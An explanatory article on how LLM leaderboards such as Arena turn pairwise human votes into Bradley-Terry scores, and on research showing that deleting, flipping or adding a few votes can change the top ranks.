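# How Fragile Are Rankings Built from Pairwise Human Preference Votes?

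## How pairwise votes are turned into a ranking

A pairwise preference ranking orders competitors using many human votes on which of two is better. Psychologists, sports analysts and voting researchers have long used such rankings. Since 2023 they have also become a standard way to compare large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A person types a prompt, two models answer, and the person votes for the better answer. A statistical formula then turns all the votes into one score per model. Such a ranking is fragile to the extent that its order would change if a few votes were missing, different people had voted, or some voters had tried to push a model up or down.

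The largest public ranking built this way is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. LMSYS, the research collective behind the project, gave it its own site with *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024), and it became LMArena. In January 2026, the company that grew out of the project shortened the name to Arena. Arena's text leaderboard of 22 November (Arena, 2026) ranked 427 models using 9,241,799 votes.

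A lot of money now depends on these rankings. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that every major lab uses Arena and that its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue. By October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Arena's *FAQ* acknowledges that its customers include model labs, so it sells services to companies whose products it ranks. Those companies also gain publicity from a high rank, and *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) begins its case for worrying about manipulation with these "substantial promotional benefits."

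### From prompt to leaderboard

Suppose a visitor asks for a packing list for a week in Norway. Arena draws two models, typically giving each public model about the same chance, and shows their answers side by side without names. The visitor picks one of the answers, calls a tie, or abstains. The names appear afterwards, and only votes cast before they appear count towards the official ranking. The calculation uses only which two models met and whether the result was a win, a loss or a tie, so a narrow preference counts as much as an overwhelming one.

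Arena excludes some votes before it computes the ranking, using filters listed in its *Leaderboard Changelog*. One thins out very common prompts, which removes around 10% of submitted votes. Another drops conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its identity (under 4%). A third, in place since September 2025, removes voters with statistically anomalous patterns. Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from ordinary one-model chats that it converts into anonymous battles partway through. Those votes favoured the left-hand answer and models from the same company as the one used earlier in the conversation, so Arena added correction terms for both.

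Arena then refits the scores of all the models together. Its policy, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, is to add a new model to the public list once the model has at least 1,000 votes and its rating has settled. The policy also lets companies test unreleased models privately.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The formula at the centre of the refit is much older than AI. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who formalized it in 1952. Each competitor i has a score s_i, and the chance that i beats j depends only on the difference between their scores:

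P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

If i and j have equal scores, i has a 50% chance of beating j. The chance rises to 73% if i's score is 1 higher and 88% if it is 2 higher, and it approaches 100% without reaching it as the difference grows. The odds of i beating j are exp(s_i − s_j).

The scores can't be observed directly, so the software estimates them from the votes by maximum likelihood. For any candidate set of scores, the formula gives the probability of the result that occurred in each vote. The product of these probabilities over all the votes measures how well the candidate scores fit the record, and the software chooses the scores that make this product largest. With those scores, each model's expected number of wins across all its battles equals the number it actually won.

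In a small example with three models and 100 votes on each pair, A beats B 60 times, B beats C 60 times, and A and C split their votes 50–50. No set of scores can reproduce all three results, because if A is better than B and B is better than C, the formula requires A to beat C by more than either of those margins. The best-fitting scores give A a 53% chance against B, B a 53% chance against C, and A a 57% chance against C. A's estimated chance against B is lower than the 60% of votes it won because A only tied with C. Results on one pair affect estimates for other models across the whole leaderboard too. Min and colleagues point out that, with enough votes in the system, a new vote on any pair can shift the rank of a third model.

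Producing a single list requires this compromise. With 427 models there are 90,951 possible pairs, each with its own true win rate, but the Bradley-Terry model has only 426 free parameters to describe them. As Fang and colleagues note, it cannot represent a rock-paper-scissors pattern.

### From scores to points

Raw scores are small and can be negative, so Arena stretches them onto a scale borrowed from chess, where 400 points mean a tenfold change in the odds:

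P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

Here R is the score in points, and one unit of s in the earlier formula equals about 174 points. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, write the conversion as 400 times the score, which matches the tenfold rule only if the fit uses powers of 10 instead of powers of e. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 50 points to every model would change nothing. To fix the scale, Arena held one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 in the version that Huang and colleagues describe.

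| Gap in points | Odds for the higher model | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 to 1 | 51.4% |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64.0% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |

Gaps at the top of the board are closer to the first row than the second. On 22 November the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, had 1,527 points, 7 more than the runner-up, which gave it an expected win rate of 51% against that model. The tenth-place model had 1,501 points, so the leader's expected win rate against it was about 54%.

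### Ties

The basic formula does not account for ties. According to Huang and colleagues, Arena handles them by entering every decisive vote as two matches with the same result and every tie as one win and one loss. This is equivalent to counting a decisive vote as one win and a tie as half a win for each side.

Counting ties as half-wins brings scores closer together than discarding them does. Suppose A beats B 45 times, loses 25 times and ties 30 times. With ties as half-wins, A has 60 wins out of 100, a gap of about 70 Elo points. Without the ties, A has 45 wins out of 70, a gap of about 102 points. Both figures are valid, but the larger one describes only the votes in which people chose a winner.

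Excluding ties changes Arena's scores and slightly alters its ranking. In a November 2026 table from Arena, the top model had 1,526 points on 4,273 votes and led tenth place by 29 points. In the version without ties, the top model had 1,550 points on 3,309 votes and led tenth place by 36. Judging by the vote counts, an Anthropic model also moved up from eleventh place to ninth. Other statistical methods, such as the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models, give a tie its own probability.

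### Why Arena gave up Elo updates

Arena did not start with this procedure. It first used the rating system that Arpad Elo devised for chess, which adjusts two ratings after each contest and leaves all the others alone:

new R_i = old R_i + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The expected result is the win probability from the point formula above, and K scales the change in rating. A copy of Arena's old code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and software, sets K to 4 and starts every model at 1,000. If two models have equal ratings, the winner gains 2 points and the loser drops 2. If the winner started 400 points behind, it gains 3.6, because its win was less expected.

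These updates suit chess players, whose skill changes over time, so recent games should count for more than games from ten years ago. A fixed version of an AI model does not change, so the constant adjustment mostly adds noise, and the final rating depends partly on the order in which the votes arrived. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, explain that a running score adapts when conditions change but never settles, while a fit to the whole batch of votes converges on the true scores, if they exist. Arena switched to the batch fit in December 2023, when it had about 130,000 votes. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) gave the reasons as "significantly more stable ratings and precise confidence intervals".

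Outside researchers partly agree. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that Elo rankings depended heavily on the user's settings. But the researchers found Bradley-Terry accurate only when every model had a similar number of comparisons, and they preferred Glicko, a rating system from competitive video gaming. Arena has since started weighting battles in inverse proportion to how often they appear. This addresses the over-representation of some models but can't make up for the votes a new model hasn't yet received. Arena also reported that the change widened its uncertainty ranges.

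### Intervals and ranks

Arena originally computed those ranges with the bootstrap. It drew N votes at random from the full set of N, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some votes appeared two or three times and about 37% did not appear at all. It then refit the scores to the drawn votes and repeated the process many times. The range that held the middle 95% of a model's scores was its bootstrap interval. In July 2025 Arena replaced the resampling with a direct formula, which is much faster and gave nearly identical intervals when Arena compared the two.

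For years, LMArena also used the intervals to set the ranks. A model's rank was 1 plus the number of models whose intervals lay wholly above its own, so models with overlapping intervals could share a rank. This rule favored models with few votes, because their intervals were wide and few rivals' intervals lay wholly above them. In November 2025, LMArena began listing models in order of score, each with a "rank spread" from the best to the worst rank that the intervals allow. The best rank in the spread is the model's rank under the old rule.

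Two models from the Chinese company Moonshot in the November 2026 Arena table show the difference between the old and current ranking rules. The first ranked 20th, with a score of 1,487 ±4 from 41,402 votes and a rank spread of 11 to 32. The second ranked 24th, with a score of 1,485 ±10 from 3,995 votes and a rank spread of 9 to 50. Under the old rule, the second model would have ranked 9th and the first 11th, even though the second had a lower score and about a tenth of the votes.

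LMArena describes two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, which counts too many models as tied. In the same table, the second-place model has a spread of 1 to 3 and the fourth-place model has a spread of 3 to 10. They count as tied because both spreads include rank 3, even though their score intervals, 1,517 to 1,527 and 1,501 to 1,513, do not overlap.

### Four meanings of "fragile"

These intervals all measure chance variation in the sample, or how much the scores might change if similar people cast another batch of votes in the same way. More votes shrink this uncertainty, but slowly. A 7-point lead corresponds to a 51% win rate, and telling that apart from an even match takes nearly 10,000 direct votes on that pair if votes are treated like coin tosses. Indirect comparisons through other models reduce the number of direct votes needed.

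A ranking can also depend on a few particular votes. The bootstrap leaves out more than a third of the votes each time, but at random, so the missing wins and losses largely cancel. Worst-case deletion removes only the votes that keep one model above another. Huang and colleagues stress that a ranking can be this sensitive without manipulation or bad data. The sensitivity is a property of the finished calculation, and even a ranking with reasonably narrow confidence intervals can have it.

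The ranking also depends on who votes. Suppose programmers prefer model A to model B 70% of the time and everyone else prefers B to A 70% of the time. With equal numbers of each, the two models tie. With 60% programmers, A wins 54% of the votes and leads by 28 points, about the distance between first and tenth place on Arena in November. More votes from the same crowd won't remove this dependence, since they only make the estimate of that crowd's average preference more precise.

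Finally, strategic voting breaks the assumption that a vote reports a preference. A voter who wants one model to rise can vote for it regardless of what it answers, if they can tell which anonymous answer came from that model. Votes on pairs that don't include the model can also help it rise, because the fit links all the scores. The calculation treats a strategic vote that passes the filters the same as a sincere one, so it narrows the intervals just as much.

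## Theory: why a few votes can decide the order

Suppose people have cast 10,000 votes on two models, A and B, and A has won 5,098 to 4,902. A's win rate is 50.98%, which gives it a lead of about 7 Elo points. This lead is barely statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Two equally good models would be at least this far apart only about one time in twenty.

Deleting 197 of A's wins leaves A with 4,901, one fewer than B, so removing 1.97% of the votes reverses the order. Changing A's wins into losses reverses it with only 99 changes, because each change also gives B a win. Deleting 197 votes at random would hardly change A's lead, because about 100 would be wins for A and 97 wins for B. A would still lead by about 192 votes, give or take 14.

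More votes don't necessarily make the order harder to reverse. Between equally good models, chance typically produces a lead of about √N votes after N votes, so a lead has to reach about 1.96 × √N to be significant. As N grows, that threshold becomes a smaller share of all the votes. The table compares the threshold with the expected lead of a model that wins 51% of the time.

| Direct votes | Smallest significant lead | As a share | Expected lead at a 51% win rate | As a share |
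|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 196 votes | 1.96% | 200 votes | 2% |
| 100,000 | 620 votes | 0.62% | 2,000 votes | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,960 votes | 0.20% | 20,000 votes | 2% |

Deleting some of the leader's wins reverses the order if the number deleted is one more than its lead in votes. With a million votes, a lead of 0.7 points is statistically significant, yet deleting 0.2% of the votes can reverse it. A large leaderboard can therefore report significant leads that would be reversed by deleting a very small share of its votes.

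When the gap in quality is fixed, though, more votes don't make the order more fragile. If A really wins 51% of the time, its lead grows in proportion to the number of votes, and the share of votes needed to reverse it settles at 2%, the difference between the win rate and the loss rate. Extra votes only bring the measured lead closer to that figure. After 1,000 votes, chance could easily put A's lead anywhere from −4% to 8%. After a million, it will almost certainly be between 1.8% and 2.2%. Only a larger gap in quality makes the order harder to reverse. The share needed is 2.9% for a 10-point gap and 28% for a 100-point gap.

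### How much one vote counts

On a real leaderboard, votes on many pairs feed into every score, so counting wins no longer identifies the votes that matter most. Testing every possible deletion is impractical, since testing just every pair of the 57,477 Arena votes that Huang and colleagues analysed would take 1.65 billion refits. They instead adapted an approximation that Broderick, Giordano and Meager devised for economics in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020). It estimates the effect of removing each vote separately, sorts the votes by that estimate, and adds up the estimates for the votes whose removal would do most to change the order.

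The estimate for one vote is its influence score, which comes from the equation that the Bradley-Terry fit solves. For vote n, let x_n be a list with one entry per model: 1 for the first model in the matchup, −1 for the second, and 0 for every other model. This matchup vector turns the Bradley-Terry model into an ordinary logistic regression, as Fang and colleagues note. Let y_n be 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost, let p_n be the predicted chance of a win, and give each vote a weight w_n, normally 1. The best-fitting scores satisfy

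Σ w_n x_n (y_n − p_n) = 0

This is the condition from the previous section that each model's expected wins equal its actual wins. Deleting a vote lowers its weight from 1 to 0. To find the effect of a small change in the weight, differentiate the equation with respect to w_n. Vote n's own term changes, and so do all the predictions, because the scores s move. The two changes have to cancel:

x_n (y_n − p_n) − H (∂s/∂w_n) = 0, where H = Σ p_m (1 − p_m) x_m x_mᵀ

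The sum in H, the information matrix, runs over all the votes. Solving for the change in the scores gives

∂s/∂w_n = H⁻¹ x_n (y_n − p_n)

H has an inverse only after the software fixes one model's score. A vote's influence on the gap between A and B is A's entry in the result minus B's. Deleting the vote changes the gap by about the same amount in the opposite direction.

The last factor, y_n − p_n, measures how surprising the result is. If a model has a 90% chance of winning, the factor is 0.1 when it wins and −0.9 when it loses, which is nine times as large in magnitude. A loss to an equally strong model gives −0.5. If a tie counts as half a win, a 90% favourite that ties gets −0.4, nearly the same as for a loss to an equal.

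The matchup vector x_n records which two models the vote compares, and the inverse information matrix determines how far their scores move. Each vote adds p(1 − p) to the information about its pair, which is 0.25 for an even match but 0.09 for a 90–10 mismatch. A model's score therefore moves more easily if it has few votes, or mostly votes from lopsided matchups, than if it has many votes against close rivals. The matrix also captures the vote's effect on other models through shared opponents.

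In a small example, A and B have split 100 votes 50–50. A has also beaten a weak model, C, in 900 of 1,000 votes, and B has beaten C in 9,000 of 10,000. The fit gives A and B equal scores. Deleting one vote would change the gap as follows:

| Deleted vote | A's change relative to B |
|---|---|
| A's loss to C | +1.33 points |
| A's loss to B | +0.81 points |
| A's win over C | −0.15 points |
| B's loss to C | −0.13 points |

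An upset by C therefore hurts A more than a direct loss to B does, partly because B has so many votes that beating A barely moves its score. If A and B had equal records, the direct loss would hurt A slightly more. An upset by C hurts B only a tenth as much as it hurts A, because B has ten times as many votes against C.

If A trailed by 2.5 points in otherwise similar data, deleting two of its losses to C, or 0.02% of the 11,100 votes, would put it ahead. In the two-vote reversal that Huang and colleagues found in Arena data, both deleted votes were also losses to far weaker models.

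Huang and colleagues' printed influence score for logistic regression contains an extra factor of p(1 − p). This does not follow from the derivation, where the factor appears only inside H. It also disagrees with their own general formula and with the one in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026). With the extra factor, an upset loss by a 90% favourite would count for 0.081, less than the 0.125 for a loss between equals. Their method did pick out upsets, which suggests that the factor is a misprint. Even an error in the code could not have produced false reversals, because they refit the scores without the chosen votes before reporting a change.

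The same formula covers added and flipped votes. Oyarhoseini and colleagues treat a flip as deleting the original vote and adding its opposite. Flipping a 90% favourite's win removes a surprise of 0.1 and adds one of −0.9, a total change of 1. The total is 1 for every decisive vote, whatever the odds. Flipping a vote between equals therefore has twice the effect of deleting it. This is why 99 flips had the same effect as 197 deletions. For an upset against a 90% favourite, flipping has only 11% more effect than deleting.

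Adding up influence scores is an approximation, since each deletion slightly changes the effect of the next. In the two-model example, it gives 200 as the number of deletions needed to erase A's lead, when the true number is 196. The error can be more serious if several influential votes mask one another's effects. Each may seem to matter little while the others remain, even though deleting all of them would change the models' scores substantially. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2025) found in *Approximations to Worst-Case Data Dropping* that many such shortcuts missed real fragility even in simple linear regression. Only a method that removes the most influential point, recalculates, and repeats passed all their tests. A failed search therefore does not prove that a ranking is robust, although a reversal confirmed by a refit is certain.

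### Signal, noise and shape

Besides the search method, Broderick and colleagues (*Econometrica*, 2025) explained when a few observations can overturn a conclusion. One of their examples is a randomized trial of microcredit with about 16,500 households. The estimated effect of access to loans was a $4.55 reduction in household business profits every two weeks, with a standard error of $5.88. Deleting one household changed the estimate to a gain of $0.40, and deleting 15 changed it to a statistically significant gain of $7.03.

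Their general rule uses three quantities. The signal, Δ, is how far the estimate has to move before the conclusion changes. For a ranking, that is the score gap between two models. The noise, σ, is the standard error multiplied by √N, which removes the effect of sample size. The shape, T_α, is the total influence of the most damaging share α of the observations, divided by the noise. According to the influence approximation, deleting that share can overturn the conclusion when

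Δ / σ ≤ T_α

In the two-model example, the gap is 0.0392 on the raw Bradley-Terry scale and the noise is almost exactly 2, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.0196. All of A's wins have the same influence, and T_α is very close to α for an almost even match. Under the rule, deleting about 1.96% of the votes should therefore close the gap, which matches the count.

The shape varies less between datasets than the noise does. When α is 1%, Broderick and colleagues calculate a shape of 0.0266 if the influence scores follow a normal distribution, and it cannot exceed 0.0995. For votes between two equal models it is 0.01. Extreme outliers lower the shape, to 0.0022 for the very heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, and make a conclusion fragile mainly by raising the noise. So the signal-to-noise ratio largely determines whether a conclusion survives.

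As the data grow, the noise and the shape both settle at values above zero. Deleting a fixed share of the data can therefore still move the estimate by roughly the same amount, so a conclusion with a weak enough signal stays fragile however large the sample gets.

A few votes can decide the order even when the statistical model is correct. Broderick and colleagues simulated regressions with 5,000 data points in which the model was exactly right and the errors were normal. In the noisiest of these datasets, deleting less than 1% of the points was enough to change the sign of the estimate. Similarly, if every vote were an independent toss of the same 51–49 coin, deleting slightly over 2% of the votes would typically reverse the order. A close contest is therefore fragile even without pooling voters who want different things, though such pooling can cause further problems.

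### Why a standard error can miss this

The standard error is σ/√N, so a gap Δ becomes significant once Δ/σ exceeds 1.96/√N. This threshold falls as the number of votes, N, grows, but the threshold for surviving the deletion of 1% of the votes stays the same. For two nearly equal models, the two thresholds are equal at 38,416 direct votes. Beyond that number, a lead can be significant and still be reversed by deleting less than 1% of the votes.

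A finding of no difference is even easier to overturn. Suppose A and B are exactly tied after a million votes. Deleting about 1,960 of B's wins, or 0.2% of the votes, gives A a statistically significant lead. Broderick and colleagues show that, in general, deleting at most a fixed share of the data, however small, can make a non-significant result significant if the sample is large enough.

Broderick and colleagues prove an upper limit for the shape, which implies that, under the approximation, deleting m votes can overturn a lead of at most √m standard errors. Deleting two votes can therefore overturn a lead of at most 1.4 standard errors, which is short of the 1.96 needed for significance. So if deleting two votes changes the leader, the lead was almost certainly not significant, and a correct confidence interval for the gap would have included zero. The microcredit estimate is consistent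 with this limit, since it was only 0.8 standard errors from zero when removing one household reversed it.

Deleting four votes could in principle overturn a significant lead, but only if those votes carried nearly all the influence in the dataset. When votes count about equally, overturning the lead takes closer to 2√N deletions. Worst-case deletion therefore adds the most new information about large leaderboards, where a significant lead can depend on hundreds or thousands of votes that are still a tiny share of the total.

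Huang and colleagues argue that sensitivity to a few votes matters because people use a ranking to predict which model will do best on future tasks, and the tasks in the data are not a perfect random sample of those. Analysts usually assume that a small mismatch does little harm, but if 0.2% of the votes decide the order, a small mismatch could reverse it. The worst-case share is the least that would have to change to reverse the order. A real change in users or prompts would rarely remove only one model's wins, so most real changes would need to be much larger to have that effect.

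Statistical methods alone cannot fix a weak signal, because analysts already choose methods that keep the noise low, and the signal depends on how different the models really are. Broderick and colleagues conclude that an investigator with a fragile result needs to ask a different question or use different data. For a leaderboard, that question might be whether a model belongs among the top ten, which can have a firm answer even when the order of first and second does not. However, the models ranked tenth and eleventh can be just as close.

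### Elo and the order of the votes

The batch fit gives the same scores whatever order the votes arrived in, but with Arena's earlier Elo updates, the order can change the scores substantially. With K = 32, a standard value for novice chess players, a single win between equally rated models changes the gap between them by 32 points, more than the gap between first and tenth place on Arena's November leaderboard.

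If A wins the first vote and B wins the second, B finishes 3 points ahead. B gains more from its win than A did because B was rated lower by then. If the order of the votes is reversed, A finishes 3 points ahead, even though each model still has one win.

Over a longer contest between two close models, each new vote at K = 32 reduces the effect of all earlier votes on the Elo gap by about 9%, so a vote loses half its effect after about seven more. Suppose A's true win rate is 50.98%, as in the opening example. Its Elo lead would fluctuate around the true 7 points with a standard deviation of roughly 75 points, and B would be ahead about 46% of the time, no matter how many votes were collected. With K = 4, the value in Arena's old code, the standard deviation would be about 26 points and B would be ahead about 40% of the time.

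In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) used simulations to study how Elo ratings depend on the order of results. They generated 1,000 results between two models that both started at 1,400 points, with a win rate of 51%, 55% or 60% for the better one. They then shuffled these results into up to 10,000 orders and recalculated the ratings for each. At a 60% win rate, the ratings were stable. Near 50%, the two ratings kept crossing within a single sequence, and larger values of K made this worse. Averaging over about 100 shuffles removed most of the instability.

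They also simulated chains of three models in which A played only B, and B also played C. In one case, A beat B 51% of the time and B beat C 75% of the time, so the right order was A, B, C:

| Calculation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 16, one order | 1,440 | 1,481 | 1,279 |
| K = 16, average of 100 orders | 1,460 | 1,453 | 1,287 |
| K = 1, one order | 1,438 | 1,455 | 1,307 |
| K = 1, average of 100 orders | 1,434 | 1,454 | 1,312 |

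With K = 16, a single order put B 41 points ahead of A, but averaging over orders correctly put A ahead by 7. With K = 1, even the average gave the wrong ranking. Boubdir and colleagues attribute this to updates too small to capture the relationship in time. B gained points from its easy wins over C, while A, which met only B, had not yet caught up. A small K reduces the swings but can leave the ratings short of where they would eventually settle.

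Human votes on answers to 400 prompts gave similar results. Ratings for two models from Google's Flan family, one of which won 64% of the decisive votes, were consistent across settings. Ratings for two Dolly models, which split the votes 51–49, were volatile when computed from a single order of the votes and steadier after 100 shuffles with a fairly small K. Boubdir and colleagues recommend at least 100 shuffles, and a smaller K when models are close.

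However, shuffling the votes cannot correct for an unlucky sample. If A's true win rate is 51%, B will win the majority of 1,000 votes about a quarter of the time, and every reordering will contain the same majority. The error bars that Boubdir and colleagues report for their averages measure only the variation between shuffles, so they can be narrow even when the order is wrong. Their paper came out in November 2023, a month before Arena switched to the batch fit.

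## Audits of published votes: deleting, flipping and adding comparisons

Two research groups have searched real votes for small sets that decide the outcome. Huang and colleagues, at MIT and IBM, searched nine public datasets for the fewest deletions that would change first place. In May 2026 Oyarhoseini and colleagues, at the University of Waterloo, repeated the deletion search on seven of the nine. They also tested flipping votes and adding new ones.

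### How the search works

Huang and colleagues wrote a program for the search. To check whether deleting 57 votes, or 0.1% of the Arena data, can change the top five, it goes through these steps:

1. It fits the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes.
2. It pairs each model in the top five with each model outside it. With 64 models, that makes 295 pairs. The top five can change only if at least one of these pairs reverses, so the program starts with the pair whose scores are closest.
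3. It calculates the influence of every vote in the dataset on the gap between those two models, including votes on other pairs.
4. It picks the 57 votes that do most to keep the higher model ahead and adds up their influence scores.
5. If the total predicts a reversal, it deletes those votes and refits the model. If the order has changed, it stops and lists the votes. Otherwise it moves on to the next pair.

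A run on about 50,000 votes took under three minutes on a laptop.

Refitting the ranking without the selected votes rules out false positives, and in all nine datasets the refit confirmed that deleting them changed the leader. The program can still miss reversals, because it normally refits only when the influence scores predict one. Masking can hide others, because the program does not recalculate after each deletion, a slower method that Huang and colleagues left for future work. Their counts are therefore upper limits on the fewest deletions needed to change the leader.

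### First place and the places below it

| Data | Who judged | Votes or games | Deletions that change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | People | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | People | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
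| Search Arena (answers using web search) | People | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI | 2,400 | 40 | 1.67% |
| ATP tennis | – | 278 | 6 | 2.16% |
| MT-bench | People | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

The percentages make the datasets look more different than they are. Each vote involves two models, so the average model appears in a third of the votes on MT-bench, which has six models, but in only 3% of the votes on Arena, which has 64. Votes between unrelated models lower the percentage without narrowing the gap between the top two.

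In slides for *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top LLM Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues give the rule of thumb that a finding is questionable if deleting less than 1% of the data changes it. Only MT-bench and tennis pass this test. If two models are compared only with each other, the leader must be ahead by about 3.5 Elo points to pass, regardless of the number of votes.

MT-bench has 80 carefully written questions, and its human judges were 58 experts, mostly graduate students. Huang and colleagues suggest that the questions and the experts explain its robustness. But its leader, GPT-4, may simply have been well ahead of the runner-up, Claude-v1. Good questions and careful judges may help to separate models, but they can't create a large gap between two similar ones. In the same experts' votes, second place is much more fragile than first. Oyarhoseini and colleagues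 needed to delete only 13 votes, or 0.39%, to change which two models were on top.

The basketball result shows that rankings can be fragile even without careless voters, since every game has a definite winner. Huang and colleagues pooled all seasons for the 50 teams with the most games and found that the best teams had similar ratings. Fourteen of the 17 deleted records form consecutive pairs in the file, which suggests that the file lists games twice and that the real number of decisive games is nearer ten.

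The previous section raised the hope that membership of the top ten might be firmer than the order of first and second. In the Arena data it was weaker:

| Boundary | Deletions, human judges | Deletions, AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Top 3 | 29 | 24 |
| Top 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Top 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Top 20 | 1 | 2 |

Deleting one win by Gemini Pro over Mixtral 8x7B dropped Gemini Pro out of the top ten based on human votes. The top three were the hardest to change, and the sixth-place model entered them after the program deleted 29 of that model's losses. In every case, each deleted vote involved at least one of the two models that changed places.

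Huang and colleagues conclude that neither human nor AI judging is consistently more fragile. On Arena, the human votes were slightly more sensitive at most boundaries, while on MT-bench the AI judgments were more sensitive at every boundary they tested. These counts measure how close the models were to each other, not how good the judging was. For example, an AI judge that always preferred the longer answer could produce a very robust ranking, but it would rank the models by answer length.

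### The two votes that decided first place

The two decisive Arena votes were both upsets, in which a user preferred a much weaker model's answer to one from a preview version of GPT-4. One user asked how to make Python classes that others could install with pip, Python's package installer, and preferred the answer from Vicuna-13B. The other, a computer science student who wanted challenging C++ projects for a CV, preferred the answer from StripedHyena-Nous-7B. StripedHyena ranked 45th of 64. Huang and colleagues place Vicuna 43rd in one passage and 22nd in another.

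The paper is also inconsistent about which GPT-4 preview was originally first. In some passages, the January 2024 version, GPT-4-0125-preview, loses first place to the November 2023 version, GPT-4-1106-preview. But the appendix prints the losing answers from the two deleted votes, and both came from the January version. Deleting a model's losses can only raise it relative to the others, so the November version must have been first and the January version must have overtaken it. The conflicting passages may be left over from a September 2025 draft, which does put the January version first. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* repeats the error, describing the leader as falling to second because two of its own losses were deleted.

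Huang and colleagues had a later model, GPT-5.1, compare the answers, and it rated GPT-4's clearly better both times. Vicuna's answer breaks off mid-sentence, and several of StripedHyena's suggestions have little to do with C++, such as an app built with Apple's augmented reality tools. In MIT News' *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* (2026), Tamara Broderick, the senior author, said of the voters that "maybe they mis-clicked or weren't paying attention", but added that nobody can know what they were thinking. GPT-4's answer came first in both comparisons, so the result would be firmer if GPT-5.1 had also compared the answers in the opposite order.

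Two strange votes don't show that the Arena data are unusually bad. Even a model that beats a weak opponent 95% of the time loses one vote in 20, and the search tends to select such losses because they have the most influence. The Bradley-Terry fit doesn't use the prompts or answers, so any other loss by the same GPT-4 version to Vicuna would have had exactly the same influence. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that other sets of votes could have the same effect. Reading the listed votes is therefore a poor way to find out why a ranking is fragile, although it may reveal mistakes.

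### Flipping and adding votes

Oyarhoseini and colleagues used the same kind of influence score to choose which votes to delete, flip or add, up to a limit of 5% of each dataset. The table compares the number of changes they needed to replace the leader with the number of deletions Huang and colleagues needed. In the last column, the program could choose both the pair and the winner.

| Data | Deletions (Huang) | Deletions (Oyarhoseini) | Flips | Additions |
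|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human judges | 2 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 9 | 9 | 6 | 21 |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 50 | 25 | None found |
| WebDev Arena | 18 | 179 | 12 | None found |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 | 92 | 46 | None found |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 24 | 15 | 55 |
| ATP tennis | 6 | 6 | 3 | 9 |

On MT-bench, Vision Arena and the tennis data, the program needed exactly half as many flips as deletions, as the theory predicts for evenly matched models.

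The failed additions are harder to believe. Flipping a vote changes its surprise by 1. Adding a win for the runner-up over the leader contributes at least 0.5, and votes between those two move their gap the most, so about two additions should match one flip. That would mean roughly 92 additions on MT-bench, 50 on Vision Arena and 24 on WebDev Arena, all well within the budget. The program probably considered each possible vote only once, whereas real voters can cast the same vote repeatedly. That would also explain why it needed nine additions on the Arena data when six should have been enough. These three datasets are therefore less resistant to added votes than the results suggest, which matters because an outsider can add votes to a leaderboard but can't delete them.

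Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried a version in which they chose only the matchups, and the higher-ranked model always won. Nine such votes still changed the leader on the Arena data, so the choice of matchups alone can decide first place when two models are this close.

The ranking as a whole was much more robust than its top place. Oyarhoseini and colleagues measured changes in the ranking with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. On the Arena data, 30 flips chosen to change the ranking as much as possible lowered τ to about 0.985. This means that about 15 of the 2,016 pairs among the 64 models changed order. Thirty deletions changed the order of about six pairs. The effect was larger on smaller datasets. Thirty flips lowered τ to about 0.65 on WebDev Arena and close to zero on the 278 tennis matches.

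### Why the two audits disagree

Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed more deletions on four datasets and the same number on the other three. Their datasets are the same size as the other paper's, except for four extra votes in their copy of Vision Arena. Both papers describe counting a tie as half a win for each side. The treatment of ties can affect the result. MIT News gives the MT-bench result as 83 of 2,575 evaluations, probably from a version without ties. But ties can't explain the difference for NBA games, which have none and where the counts are 17 and 24.

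The search methods are the more likely cause. Oyarhoseini and colleagues always used the one-step Newton correction, which accounts for how a deletion changes the information matrix. Huang and colleagues describe it as an option alongside the plain influence score. But the correction should usually improve the choice of votes, so it doesn't explain why the program that always used it needed more deletions. Neither paper gives enough detail to trace the difference further.

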